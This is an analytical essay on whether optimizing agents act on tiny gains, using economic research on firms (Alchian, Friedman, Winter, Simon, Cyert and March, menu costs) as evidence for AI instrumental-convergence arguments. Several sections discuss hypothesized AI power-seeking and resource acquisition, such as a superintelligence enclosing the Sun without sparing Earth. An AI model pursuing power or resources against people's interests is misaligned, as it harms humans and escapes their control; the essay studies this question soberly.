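# Firms and organizations as evidence on whether optimizing agents act on small margins

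## The question and why firms bear on it

Some arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on the assumption that any agent, meaning anything that has goals and acts on them, will take every step that furthers its goal, however slightly. Nobody can check this on superintelligent systems, because they do not exist yet. But there are millions of business firms, and most of them have a fairly simple goal and strong reasons to pursue it. Economists also have decades of records on what firms do when a little more profit is available.

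### From a reason to an action

The assumption usually enters through the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in full in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom separates an agent's final goals, which it has for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it has because they help with the final ones. Agents with no final goals in common can still share instrumental goals. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to compute digits of pi will both do better if they stay in existence, keep their present goals, reason well, have good technology and control a lot of resources. Bostrom lists these five instrumental goals as examples and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

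That inference needs more support than it usually gets. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) splits the thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Instrumental Convergence?*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, gives a less dramatic example. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but he is not trying to become one, because the wealth is worth less to him than the time it would take to get it, and he might well fail.

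The thesis also leaves open how much a step helps, which this report calls the step's instrumental margin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses the well-known example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The machine has a reason to survive, because it can't fetch coffee if it is destroyed, but only until the coffee arrives. Broader goals give reasons on a much larger scale. The margin can also be negative. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

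A step also has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, gives the example of a traveler who could reach San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket. That ticket is a bad buy if another seller charges $400.

In *Instrumental pressure*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a numerical example to distinguish having a reason to do something from acting on it. Suppose an AI scores one point for each paperclip and could turn a human into 1,000 paperclips, but loses 1,000,000 points for killing a human. Killing someone would then score −999,000, so the AI does not do it. The 1,000 points still count in favor of the act, and Yudkowsky calls this pull "instrumental pressure", whether or not the agent acts on it.

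So far the reasons against acting have been large. The harder case is a step with a tiny positive margin and nothing much on the other side. Here the standard model of a rational agent gives a clear answer. In Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the agent faces a tree of choices and chance events. Each option A leads to a part of the tree with a value u(A), the highest expected utility the agent can reach from there (expected utility is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and added up). The agent picks the option with the highest value, so it takes A over B whenever

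u(A) − u(B) > 0.

The model sets no minimum lead for one option to be chosen over another, so on a scale from 0 to 1, a lead of 0.000001 decides the choice just as a lead of 0.5 does. Tarsney admits that this is a substantive assumption about agents, and predictions about small margins depend almost entirely on it. Tarsney also finds that the model may predict less than people hope, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by the power they give without knowing its final goals.

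Bostrom relies on the same rule when he discusses resources. Once self-copying space probes make expansion easy, an agent could find more resources worth having even if their value were "somewhat marginal". Even an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recount the paperclips. Each count would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had higher expected utility. Bostrom's condition is that acquiring the extra resources doesn't require the agent to give up anything that matters to it. The condition given on LessWrong for an agent to use every joule of energy it can reach is that, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one joule more.

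The inference is plainest in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI. Yudkowsky is answering people who expect superintelligent AIs to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else in it. Earth catches a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. He expects Arnault to refuse, and the AI too, unless it happens to care about something on Earth.

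The comparison makes the inference look slightly stronger than it is, because Arnault already has the $77 and keeps it by doing nothing, whereas most small gains have to be found and then worked for.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, rejects the general rule, arguing that a system can tend to bring about some outcome without taking every good opportunity to do so. Perfect utility maximization requires more computation than any physical system can carry out, so every real agent falls short of it. Grace calls such agents "pseudo-agents". One example is an AI that tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible and plans and forecasts as a capable executive would, but never considers building nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains. Whether real agents pass up good opportunities in this way, and whether they do so most when the gain is small, are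 empirical questions. Answering them requires a record of agents with known goals and small gains within reach.

### Why firms are a natural test, and an imperfect one

A small margin is a gain from one option over another that is small relative to the agent's total payoff. For a firm, the payoff is profit, which is counted in money, so a researcher with a company's sales records can often estimate what a different price would have earned. A researcher who wants to know whether a person missed a chance to be slightly happier has almost no evidence to use. Firms also have strong incentives to earn profit, because owners keep it, managers can lose their jobs over poor results, and rivals are ready to take the customers of a firm that does badly. There are also many firms to study, with records going back decades.

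Evidence from firms also answers one of Yudkowsky's own objections to arguing from human behavior. MIRI's essay notes that an easygoing friend who shows no wish to rule the universe has never been offered it, so his behavior doesn't show what he would do with the chance. Firms, however, have opportunities to take small gains every working day, so their record is much better evidence about slight improvements than about seizures of power. Yudkowsky also uses organizations as an illustration, contrasting those that constantly check their work for errors with relaxed ones where everyone works eight hours and goes home. Other writers have compared corporations with AI systems directly.

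The test's weakness is that firms consist of people with their own goals. An agency problem arises when the person making a decision stands to gain or lose different things from the owner. Suppose a salaried store manager could raise profit slightly by giving up a weekend to relabel the shelves, but the extra money would go to the owners. If the manager leaves the labels as they are, the firm misses a gain, but the manager may have optimized perfectly well for their own goals. Thorstad's remark that agents have several goals at once applies fairly strongly to an organization of 5,000 people.

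Measurement is also difficult because a firm's records show what it did, but seldom all the options it had or how much trouble and risk each would have involved. A change that looks like a pure gain to an outsider may have drawbacks that every employee knows about.

### Four terms, and a shop that never revisits its prices

Imagine a shop that sells 400 products and earns its owner $80,000 a year. The owner set the prices on opening day and has not looked at them since.

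*Profit maximization* means choosing the feasible action with the highest expected profit, counting the effort of finding and making a change as a cost. The owner may therefore be maximizing profit even with some prices wrong, if correcting them would cost more than it brought in.

*Satisficing* means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. What counts as good enough is set by the aspiration level, the performance target below which an organization starts to search for improvements. If the owner hopes for $70,000 and earns $80,000, the owner doesn't reconsider prices. Theories of satisficing deal partly with how such targets change.

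*Organizational slack* consists of the resources an organization holds beyond what it needs to operate and keep its members. With enough slack, the shop can survive for years with bad prices that might close it if it had none.

*X-inefficiency* means producing at higher cost than the firm's own inputs and technology require. The economist Harvey Leibenstein introduced the idea in 1966. In *X-Efficiency*, Leibenstein (2008) explains that he chose the name because existing terms such as "motivational inefficiency" seemed too narrow, and the largest sources of the waste did not seem technical to him. A stockroom so untidy that two people do the work of one would be an example. The shop's old prices are not, because they lose revenue without changing costs.

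### Three senses of "small"

Suppose the shop sells 800 packs of batteries a year and could charge five cents more per pack without losing a customer. The owner would gain $40 a year. The owner could test this by charging the higher price for a month and comparing the till records.

The gain is small relative to total profit, at $40 out of $80,000, or 0.05%. Both the definition of a small margin and the comparison with Arnault's $77 use this relative sense.

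A gain that is the same share of profit can be large or small relative to the cost of noticing it and acting on it. If the trial takes three hours and the owner values an hour at $25, it costs $75, which is more than the first year's gain but less than two years' worth. For a company with $1 billion in profit, 0.05% is $500,000 a year, enough to pay several people to look for it. Only the company has an obvious reason to act at once. Bostrom's argument about space probes also depends on how the gain compares with what it takes to get it. He argues that marginal resources are worth collecting when expansion uses few resources, and he accepts that agents that can't expand this way may often find it not worthwhile.

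A gain can also be small each time but come up very often. Five cents on one pack of batteries is trivial, but if each of the 400 products sells as often as the batteries and has the same error in its price, the total is $16,000 a year, a fifth of the shop's profit. An owner who thinks about one sale at a time will see only a five-cent gain. Evidence that people ignore five-cent gains might then be evidence that they ignore a fifth of their income, which would be much more surprising.

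### Not noticing and declining

The shop's prices could stay wrong for two reasons, and the till records would look the same in either case. The owner may not know that the batteries are too cheap. Or the owner may know but leave the price alone because relabeling is a nuisance, regular customers would complain, or $80,000 is already enough.

Writers on AI also distinguish failing to notice an option from declining it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay series on how to solve the alignment problem, observes that an AI can fail to notice power-seeking plans because its search leaves them out, including some it would have liked had it considered them. In an example from LessWrong, a program will not see extra computing power as useful until it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more when it has more to run on. An agent can decline an option only after noticing it.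 Carlsmith's example of this choice is an employee who is thinking about hacking into her company's payment system. Besides how useful the money would be, she has to weigh her chance of success, what happens if she fails, how she feels about the steps along the way, and how good her life is if she stays honest. Gallow, who has considered being a billionaire and does not think it worth the trouble, is also declining.

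Some cases fall in between. An owner who decides never to spend time on products that cost less than a dollar has declined a whole class of gains without noticing any one of them. To tell such cases apart, a researcher needs evidence beyond the outcome, such as a memo that calculates the gain and rejects it, an interview, or a trial in which someone tells the owner about the batteries and sees whether the price changes.

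Bostrom expects agents to recognize their instrumental reasons more often as they become more intelligent, so gains that firms miss through ignorance are poor evidence that a smarter agent would miss them. Gains that firms see and turn down are better evidence that a smarter agent would forgo them too, provided the same cost would deter it. People have suggested to Gallow that it would not, because acquiring resources should cost a superintelligence much less. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the costs low is already guessing what the agent wants.

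## Theories in which competition makes firms maximize

A firm forgoes the same profit whether its owner overlooks a gain or sees it and turns it down, and in either case a better-run rival can take its customers. Some economists have therefore argued that one can predict what firms do without knowing what their owners notice or want. They rely on selection, in which better performers grow and worse ones shrink or close even if no firm changes its behavior. Others think competition changes behavior within firms by giving managers a reason to try harder.

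### Alchian: survival takes a profit, not the highest profit

In the 1940s economists were arguing over whether firms maximize profit. Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) offered a way to do without the assumption that they do. A manager choosing between two projects does not know what either will earn. Each has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. If one project has the higher average profit but could also lose far more, Alchian thought it made no sense to ask which is the maximum. The manager could rank them by expected profit, but Alchian objected that an average leaves out how widely the results might vary.

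To survive, a firm only needs to make a profit, whatever the reasoning behind its decisions. It also has to beat only its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race in which the fastest runner gets the prize even if everyone loafs.

He illustrates the argument with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago by car, each picking a road at random, when only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be after a few hours, although no traveler planned anything. If the gasoline moves to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no traveler has changed course.

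The same reasoning applies to an industry in which wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already happened to use less labor relative to capital now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive, and the industry's average use of labor falls. This prediction about the industry would be correct even if no firm had responded to the higher wages.

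Luck alone can produce firms that look well managed. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have again won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's survival for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence of skill unless one knows how many companies started at the same time.

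Alchian thought real managers imitate and experiment rather than act at random. They copy what successful firms seem to have in common, which is how he explains habits like a conventional markup on cost. But he doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best available action. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock and still be well below the top of the mound, because it might have to go down before it can climb higher. When business conditions keep changing, a manager also can't compare the results of different actions. The manager can then learn only whether the firm's position is tolerable, which comes close to satisficing.

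Under Alchian's theory, the shop can therefore keep underpricing its batteries and survive. The $40 a year it loses by doing so would affect its survival only if its profit fell to within $40 of zero.

### Friedman: firms behave as if they maximized

Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization* recounts how other economists turned this reasoning into a defense of profit maximization. In 1951 Stephen Enke agreed with Alchian that economists can't assume each firm maximizes. But he argued that if firms competed intensely for long enough, only those that had optimized "almost or completely", through luck or skill, would survive. Economists could then make predictions about the whole industry as if every firm knew how to maximize profit.

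The best-known version is in Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on method in economics. Critics had pointed out that managers do not do the calculations in economics textbooks, and Friedman agreed. An expert billiard player doesn't solve equations either, but one can predict the player's shots quite well by assuming that he does. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and chose the most profitable action. Their decisions may come from habit or chance, but a firm prospers and can expand when its decisions happen to match a maximizer's, and it tends to lose resources when they don't. Friedman put even more weight on the theory's record of predictions that nobody had managed to contradict.

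Friedman's claim is much stronger than Alchian's. Suppose a town has ten bakeries, and a perfectly run bakery there would earn $100,000 a year after all costs, including the owner's time and capital. The best of the ten earns $70,000 and the worst $20,000. All ten meet Alchian's condition for survival, though even the best earns 30% less than it could. Friedman's conclusion would hold only if the bakeries earning less than $100,000 were losing business to one that earns that much, and none of the ten does.

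The two claims coincide if competition has pushed prices so low that a perfectly run bakery only just covers its costs, because a bakery that earns less than the maximum then loses money. Alchian considered this reply and called its assumption very implausible. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* also points out that he never argued that firms act as if they maximize, although readers often group him with those who did.

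A theory can also pass Friedman's test of prediction and still be wrong about small margins. Many of the predictions economists check are about the direction of a change, such as whether firms use less labor when wages rise. A firm whose profits were always 5% below the maximum would usually respond in the same direction as a maximizer.

### Winter: what selection needs

In his doctoral dissertation, finished in 1964, the economist Sidney Winter examined whether selection does what Friedman said. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that simple models of an evolving industry showed that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions he had not mentioned.

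One condition for competition to select firms that maximize is that firms keep behaving in the same way for long enough. If a bakery set its prices at random each morning, a good year would not help predict next year's prices, and the bakery's growth would not make good pricing more common. Selection among animals works because offspring inherit their parents' traits. In Winter's theory, a similar role is played by a "rule of action", such as adding 20% to average cost, which the firm keeps using as it grows. In later work with Richard Nelson, he called these rules routines.

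But selection acts on what firms do, and different rules can lead to the same action. In Winter's 1964 model, which Tokumaru describes in detail, profitable firms grow by reinvesting, firms with losses shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The industry stops changing when every remaining firm breaks even. Some of these firms may be following rules that don't involve maximizing. If adding 20% to cost happens to give the most profitable price under present conditions, a firm that always adds 20% will do as well as one that calculates the best price. Their results differ only when conditions change, and the rule-follower is driven out only if the new conditions last long enough.

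These theories also require more profitable firms to grow. An owner who takes home all the profit from a very profitable shop gains no influence on the industry. If enough badly run firms keep entering, they can remain the most common type even though each has poor prospects. Growth can also undo the advantage that caused it, since expanding firms may drive up the price of their inputs so much that their way of working is no longer the most profitable.

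Finally, selection can only favor a maximizing firm if one exists. If the best bakery in town earns $70,000 and a perfectly run one would earn more, selection might eventually fill the town with bakeries like the best one, but none of them would be maximizing. The same limit would apply to selection among AI systems.

Winter also pointed out in 1991 that selection acts on the results of a whole firm. A firm that does one thing very well can therefore survive despite blunders elsewhere, and those blunders spread as the firm grows or others copy it. This matters a good deal for small margins, because a retailer with excellent locations, for example, can underprice its batteries for decades.

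Maximizing profit might not be the best way for a firm to survive. In a 1986 simulation by Ulrich Witt, profit-maximizing firms were the most profitable but survived less well than firms following adaptive rules. The maximizers ran at almost exactly the ideal scale, which left them little room when demand changed unexpectedly. Organizational slack ordinarily looks like waste, but it may be what keeps a firm going through a bad year.

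Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, used a selection model to prove a theorem about competitive outcomes. He has since written that a good theory of the firm would show when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption, and he did not conclude that economists should drop it. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, observed that economists still often quoted Friedman's essay, while Winter's reply to it was less well known.

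### How fast selection works

Even when all of Winter's conditions hold, selection can be very slow. Take two firms of equal size, one of which grows 1 percentage point a year faster than the other. If d is the gap between their growth rates, the ratio of their sizes after t years is roughly e^(dt), which reaches 2 when

t = ln 2 / d = 0.693 / 0.01 ≈ 69 years.

After about 70 years, then, the better firm is twice as big as the worse one, which still has a third of their combined sales. At the same rate, a better method that starts with 1% of an industry's capacity would take about 460 years to reach half.

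And a gap of one percentage point is not a small margin. A firm that earns 10% a year on its capital and reinvests all its profit grows by 10% a year, so it would need a tenth more profit to grow by 11%. Correcting the shop's battery price would add 0.05% to profit, which would raise such a firm's growth from 10% to 10.005%. The firm would then need nearly 14,000 years to become twice as big as an otherwise identical rival.

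No industry stays the same for that long. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a 2017 journal issue, reviews models in which selection is incomplete or has favored the wrong firms. Carroll and Harrison found that competition among organizations could take a very long time to settle, and that weaker strategies often survived if they were established early. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, a firm's results depend on skill and luck. If luck tends to persist from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, the best results come increasingly from luck, and selection can favor less skilled firms.

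Selection works faster when profits are thin. Suppose two bakeries each sell $1,000,000 worth of bread a year, with costs of $900,000 at the first and $909,000 at the second. Both make enough money to expand. If prices fall by 9.5%, each bakery's sales drop to $905,000. The same 1% cost gap then determines which bakery can continue, because the first earns $5,000 and the second loses $4,000.

Easy entry helps because newcomers push prices down and bring new methods. Where entry is nearly impossible, an owner can make a serious mistake and stay in business. The Fraser Institute retells a story from the economist Richard Thaler, who studied with Cade Massey how American football teams choose new players. Their evidence favored trading a first-round pick for several later ones, and they explained this to Daniel Snyder, who owned the Washington team. Snyder seemed to follow the argument but then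 did the opposite, giving up picks to move higher and get a star quarterback. The team had a string of losing seasons but stayed in the league. The decision mainly affected how many games the team won, so this is only loosely a case of forgone profit.

Copying can be much faster than either. If a tenth of the firms still using a worse method switched each year, half of them would have switched in under seven years. Copying changes firms' behavior rather than selecting among firms, and some productivity studies can separate the two. It also requires someone to see which practice made the difference. An improvement worth 0.05% of profit is almost invisible from outside when profits vary by 5% a year for other reasons.

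### When competition changes what managers do

In another group of theories, competition can affect a firm without closing it, by easing the agency problem between owners and the managers they hire.

Oliver Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, considered owners who see their firm's profit but not its costs or how hard the manager works. Suppose an owner expects a profit of $100,000, and steel becomes cheaper for the whole industry, saving the firm $30,000. The manager can waste the $30,000 and still deliver the profit the owner expects. Suppose also that some rivals are run by their owners, who respond to cheaper steel by producing more. The price of the product falls and the firm loses $20,000 in revenue, so the manager can waste only $10,000, and competition has reduced X-inefficiency without closing any firm.

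Hart's result requires cost changes that affect many firms at once, and it rests on the extreme assumption that managers must reach a certain minimum income but get nothing out of income above it. David Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, showed that if managers value extra pay, as most people do, competition from owner-run firms can increase slack. In this kind of model, whether competition makes managers work harder therefore depends on what managers want, which selection theories were meant to leave out.

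In Klaus Schmidt's *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (1997), competition lowers profits and so makes the firm more likely to be liquidated, in which case the manager would lose something, such as a well-paid job. A manager who can lower that risk by cutting costs has a reason to work harder. But competition may also reduce what the owner gains from lower costs. A saving of $1 per unit is worth $50,000 to a firm that sells 50,000 units, so its owner would pay a $30,000 bonus to get it. If competition reduces sales to 20,000 units, the saving is worth only $20,000, which is less than the bonus. Because the two effects can work in opposite directions, more competition may raise effort up to a point and then lower it.

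The threat of liquidation also gives managers little reason to pursue small gains. If closure would cost a manager $200,000, a step that reduces the chance of closure by 0.01 percentage points is worth $20, which is too little for most people to give up an evening.

### What data could contradict

A profitable firm that leaves gains untaken is consistent with Alchian's theory. The theory would be hard to defend if firms that lost money year after year usually survived without outside help, or if a lasting rise in wages left an industry's use of labor unchanged even after many firms had closed and been replaced.

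Such a firm does count against Friedman's argument if it has spent a long time in a competitive industry and could have found the gain cheaply. A larger missed gain is stronger evidence, because competition should select more strongly against firms that miss it. Hidden costs could explain the missing profit, so a fair test has to specify in advance which costs count. Friedman would also have asked for a rival theory that predicts better, and would not have accepted managers' descriptions of how they decide as evidence.

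Winter argues that firms with fixed rules can match maximizers while conditions are steady, but should fall behind when conditions change. Evidence that long-established firms quickly found the most profitable response to conditions new to them would count against his account.

Hart's model predicts that manager-run firms waste less when they compete with owner-run firms that face the same changes in cost. Evidence that they waste more, especially when their managers respond strongly to pay, would favor Scharfstein's version. Schmidt's liquidation effect should be strongest in firms close to failing, so it would be hard to defend if those firms cut costs no more than safe ones did when competition increased. Selection works only by shifting production from one firm to another, so it could not explain a fall in costs in an industry where no firm had closed and market shares had not moved.

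## Theories in which firms leave gains untaken

Weak or slow selection lets a firm survive without taking every gain, but it does not explain why the people inside the firm leave some gains untaken. One possible explanation is that the gain is too small to be worth the effort. Others are that people stopped looking once results were good enough, or that they get nothing for acting.

### Near the best price, errors cost little

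The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in 1985 that a firm can keep a slightly wrong price at almost no cost, behavior they called "near-rational". The curve of profit against price is almost flat near its peak, so a small deviation from the best price barely reduces profit.

To put a number on this, let π(p) be the profit at price p, let p* be the best price, and suppose the firm charges p* + e. For a small error e,

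π(p* + e) ≈ π(p*) + π′(p*)·e + ½·π″(p*)·e².

The slope π′ is zero at the top of the hill, so the middle term drops out. The curvature π″ is negative there, which leaves

loss ≈ ½ · |π″(p*)| · e².

Economists call this a second-order loss because it grows with the square of the error, so an error a tenth as large causes a hundredth of the loss.

Suppose a company sells 100 − p units a month at a price of p dollars and spends $20 to make each, so its monthly profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). The best price is $60, at which it sells 40 units and earns $1,600. The curvature of the profit function is −2, so a price that is off by e dollars loses the company e² dollars a month. If it charges 10% too much, it loses $36 a month, or 2.25% of its profit. If it charges 1% too much, it loses 36 cents, or about 0.02%.

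Such an error is also hard to discover. The company could try both prices and compare its profits, but profits also vary for other reasons. Suppose monthly profit typically differs from its average by about $80. The company would then need about 40 months at each price for the $36 loss to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. It would need about 33,000 years at each price to detect the 36-cent loss by the same test.

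A cheaper supplier is much easier to notice. If the unit cost falls by 1%, from $20 to $19.80, the company saves 20 cents on each of its 40 units. That is $8 a month, or 0.5% of profit. This is a first-order gain, meaning it is proportional to the size of the change, and a manager can read it off a price list. The best price is now $59.90, but moving to it adds only one cent a month.

The shop's underpriced batteries are like the cheaper supplier, because their price is still far from the most profitable level. Errors of that kind in all 400 prices cost the owner a fifth of the shop's profit. If each price were instead 1% away from its best level, with demand like the company's, the shop would lose about 0.02% of its profit in total.

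Mankiw (1985), in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, argued that firms may not cut prices in a recession because a price slightly above the best one loses them little profit. In this model a monopoly sets its price before it knows how strong demand across the economy will be. If demand is weaker than expected, the price is too high, and the firm can correct it only by paying a "menu cost", such as the cost of printing a new catalog. The firm's gain from correcting the price is second-order, and most of the benefit would go to its customers. After a 1% fall in demand, the gain to society is 23 times the firm's gain if the price elasticity of demand is ten (a 1% higher price cuts sales by about 10%), and over 200 times if the elasticity is two. The firm's gain works out at roughly 0.4% of its profit in the first case and 0.01% in the second.

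The firm in Mankiw's model knows about the gain it leaves untaken, but it still maximizes profit once menu costs are counted. Akerlof and Yellen's near-rational firms fall slightly short of maximizing profit, but an outsider who saw only prices could not tell them from Mankiw's.

The argument is weaker when the change in demand will last. Nath and Stretcher (2005), in a paper also titled *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, extended Mankiw's model to several periods. They found that it may take "relatively large" menu costs to stop firms from changing prices if they think the change in demand is permanent. Spending $5 on new labels isn't worthwhile if the firm recovers 36 cents only once, but the labels pay for themselves in 14 months if it recovers 36 cents every month.

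But profit can change sharply near the best price. Suppose a rival sells an identical product for $30 and customers always buy from whoever is cheaper. The company sells 70 units and makes about $700 in profit if it charges $29.99, but sells nothing if it charges $30.01. Firms in such a market therefore have a strong reason to respond to price differences of a cent or two.

Suppose that spending h hours a month looking for cheaper suppliers brings a firm 20h − h² dollars after all costs. The firm gains the most, $100, by spending ten hours. Stopping after nine loses only $1, because the tenth hour saves barely more than it costs. Never looking loses the whole $100, and the first hour alone would have brought in $19. An untaken instrumental step, such as gathering more resources, could resemble any of these cases.

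The gains in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's examples are first-order, even though they are tiny next to the agent's total. An AI that leaves a gap in its solar collectors loses energy in proportion to the gap, and Bostrom assumes that the agent gives up almost nothing to gather more resources. So if firms tolerate prices that are 1% away from the optimum, that is only weak evidence that an agent would pass up such gains. And if several agents want something that only one can have, a small step may decide who gets it, just as undercutting a rival by a cent can win a firm the market.

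### Satisficing as a procedure

All this assumes that someone could find the best option. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), doubted that people usually can. The standard theory requires them to attach a payoff to every possible outcome and rank them all consistently, and Simon knew of no evidence that people do this when choices are at all complex. He proposed a procedure that needs much less information, in which the decision-maker sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. If none does, the decision-maker lowers the aspiration level or searches more widely. If good options are easy to find, the aspiration level rises. In a 1959 survey of theories of decision-making, Simon applied the same steps to firms. A firm that misses its target looks for new courses of action while gradually lowering the target toward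 a level it can reach.

One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both satisfy this seller, which is less odd if the seller has to answer one offer before hearing the next. Simon also worked out that a perfectly rational seller would accept any offer higher than the price they could expect to get by waiting.

Suppose a seller receives one offer on each of three days and must take the third if they refuse the first two. Each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. The third offer is worth $15,000 on average, so the seller should accept anything above $15,000 on the second day. Waiting for the second day is then worth $16,250 on average, so the seller should accept no less than that on the first. A seller who follows this plan gets $16,953 on average. A satisficer who holds out for $15,000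 on both of the first two days averages $16,875, which is $78, or about 0.5%, less. A seller who takes the first offer regardless of its size averages $15,000, over 11% less than under the best plan.

The $78 is another second-order loss, so satisficing costs little when the aspiration level is roughly right. Setting that level exactly requires knowing how likely each offer is. Simon's satisficing seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, without calculating probabilities. Satisficing can save a lot of effort. Simon estimated that play from a typical middle-game position in chess could continue in about 10²⁴ ways over the next sixteen moves. In the two positions he tried, a player looking only for a good enough move had to examine fewer than 100 of these continuations.

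Satisficers can still care about very small gains. A shop owner who is aiming for $70,000 and earns $69,990 looks for another $10. At $80,000, the same owner may never look for a change that would bring in $10,000. Akerlof and Yellen's argument depends on the size of the gain, while Simon's depends more on whether the firm has already reached its target.

Rising aspirations make this difference smaller. An owner who keeps finding easy improvements should come to expect more, and in an unchanging market might get close to the maximum. Simon expected such adjustments to leave few satisfactory options. But high targets can do harm when conditions keep changing. Denrell and Marengo (2025) note in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* that in earlier research the aspiration level with the best long-run results was lower in more turbulent environments.

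One objection is that satisficing is just maximizing with the cost of search included. Simon agreed that there would be an optimal amount of searching if people knew what further search would cost and what it would find, but he thought they generally do not know this. Gigerenzer (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviews more than 60 years of research and finds that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when people know the probabilities, as in the three-day house sale, but can work very well when they do not.

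Sometimes nobody can compare the options even roughly. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon recalled his study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–35. The heads of the two agencies that ran them seemed to agree on the program's goals but kept arguing over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, they should have moved money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a gray city, while the recreation administrator saw it as somewhere for children to play together with adult guidance. A better division may have existed, but neither administrator could find out what it was.

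Simon also said that nobody had directly observed firms setting marginal cost equal to marginal revenue, as maximizers would. People do buy less when prices rise, but he pointed out that they would also do so under many other decision rules.

### The firm as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March, who had worked with Simon, extended these ideas to large companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition whose members, including managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers, want different things. Augier (2009) notes in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* that decision-makers in this tradition may have several goals and no common scale for comparing them.

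The members of the coalition never fully settle their differences. Sales staff want a full warehouse so they never have to turn a customer away, and finance staff want a nearly empty one because stock ties up cash. The company may never calculate the most profitable amount of stock. It can give each department its own target and deal with complaints as they come, buying more stock after a run of lost sales and less when cash gets short. Cyert and March called this quasi-resolution of conflict. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* groups it with three other ideas from the theory: uncertainty avoidance, organizational learning and problem-driven search.

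Problem-driven search begins when the firm misses a target and ends when someone finds an acceptable fix. Employees look first near the problem and at solutions similar to what the firm already does. If one factory goes over budget, managers examine that factory, and they have no reason to reconsider the price of a product that is selling as planned. A gain in a department without problems can therefore go unnoticed for years.

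In Cyert and March's theory, any member of the coalition may receive some of the organizational slack. Suppose a company has $1,000,000 a year to divide between workers, who would stay for $600,000, and owners, who would keep their money in the company for $250,000. The other $150,000 is slack. If the workers get $80,000 of it and the owners get $70,000, the owners' profit is $320,000. The owners have forgone a gain of $80,000, a quarter of their profit, but the money went to the workers and was not wasted. If revenue falls by $100,000 the next year, the company can pay both groups less without giving either a reason to leave.

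Researchers disagree about whether slack improves performance. *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* (Bradley, 2010) describes one school that blames slack for inefficiency and another that values it for absorbing shocks and leaving room for experiments. The evidence is mixed. A curved relationship between slack and performance fits it somewhat better than a straight line, so the effect of extra slack may depend on how much a firm already has.

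### Do firms search more when results fall short?

Several tests of the theory use shipbuilders. Greve (2003), in *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, gives two reasons why a shipbuilder might spend more on research and development (R&D). Managers may look for a solution when results are poor, and staff may use spare resources to explore ideas that don't address an immediate problem.

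Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, studied when 11 Japanese shipbuilders expanded their factories between 1974 and 1995. Expansion is risky in this industry because demand swings widely and the machinery is hard to sell. When performance was already below the aspiration level and fell further, small firms expanded less, while large firms either expanded more or did not change. Audia and Greve argue that managers of small firms see bad results as a step toward bankruptcy, while large firms can survive a failed expansion and concentrate on getting back to their target. Managers could see the shortfall in their own accounts. The study measured how much factories grew, so it does not show how much profit a firm missed by not expanding.

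Earlier results conflicted too. Audia and Greve found six studies showing that performance below the aspiration level affected firms' risk-taking. Four suggested that worse performance led to more risk-taking, and two suggested that it led to less.

*Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* combined 259 estimates from 154 studies. The results varied widely, but the evidence that firms respond to performance feedback by searching for better methods was stronger than the evidence that they respond by changing what they do. This is not very surprising, since searching usually costs less than adopting a new method.

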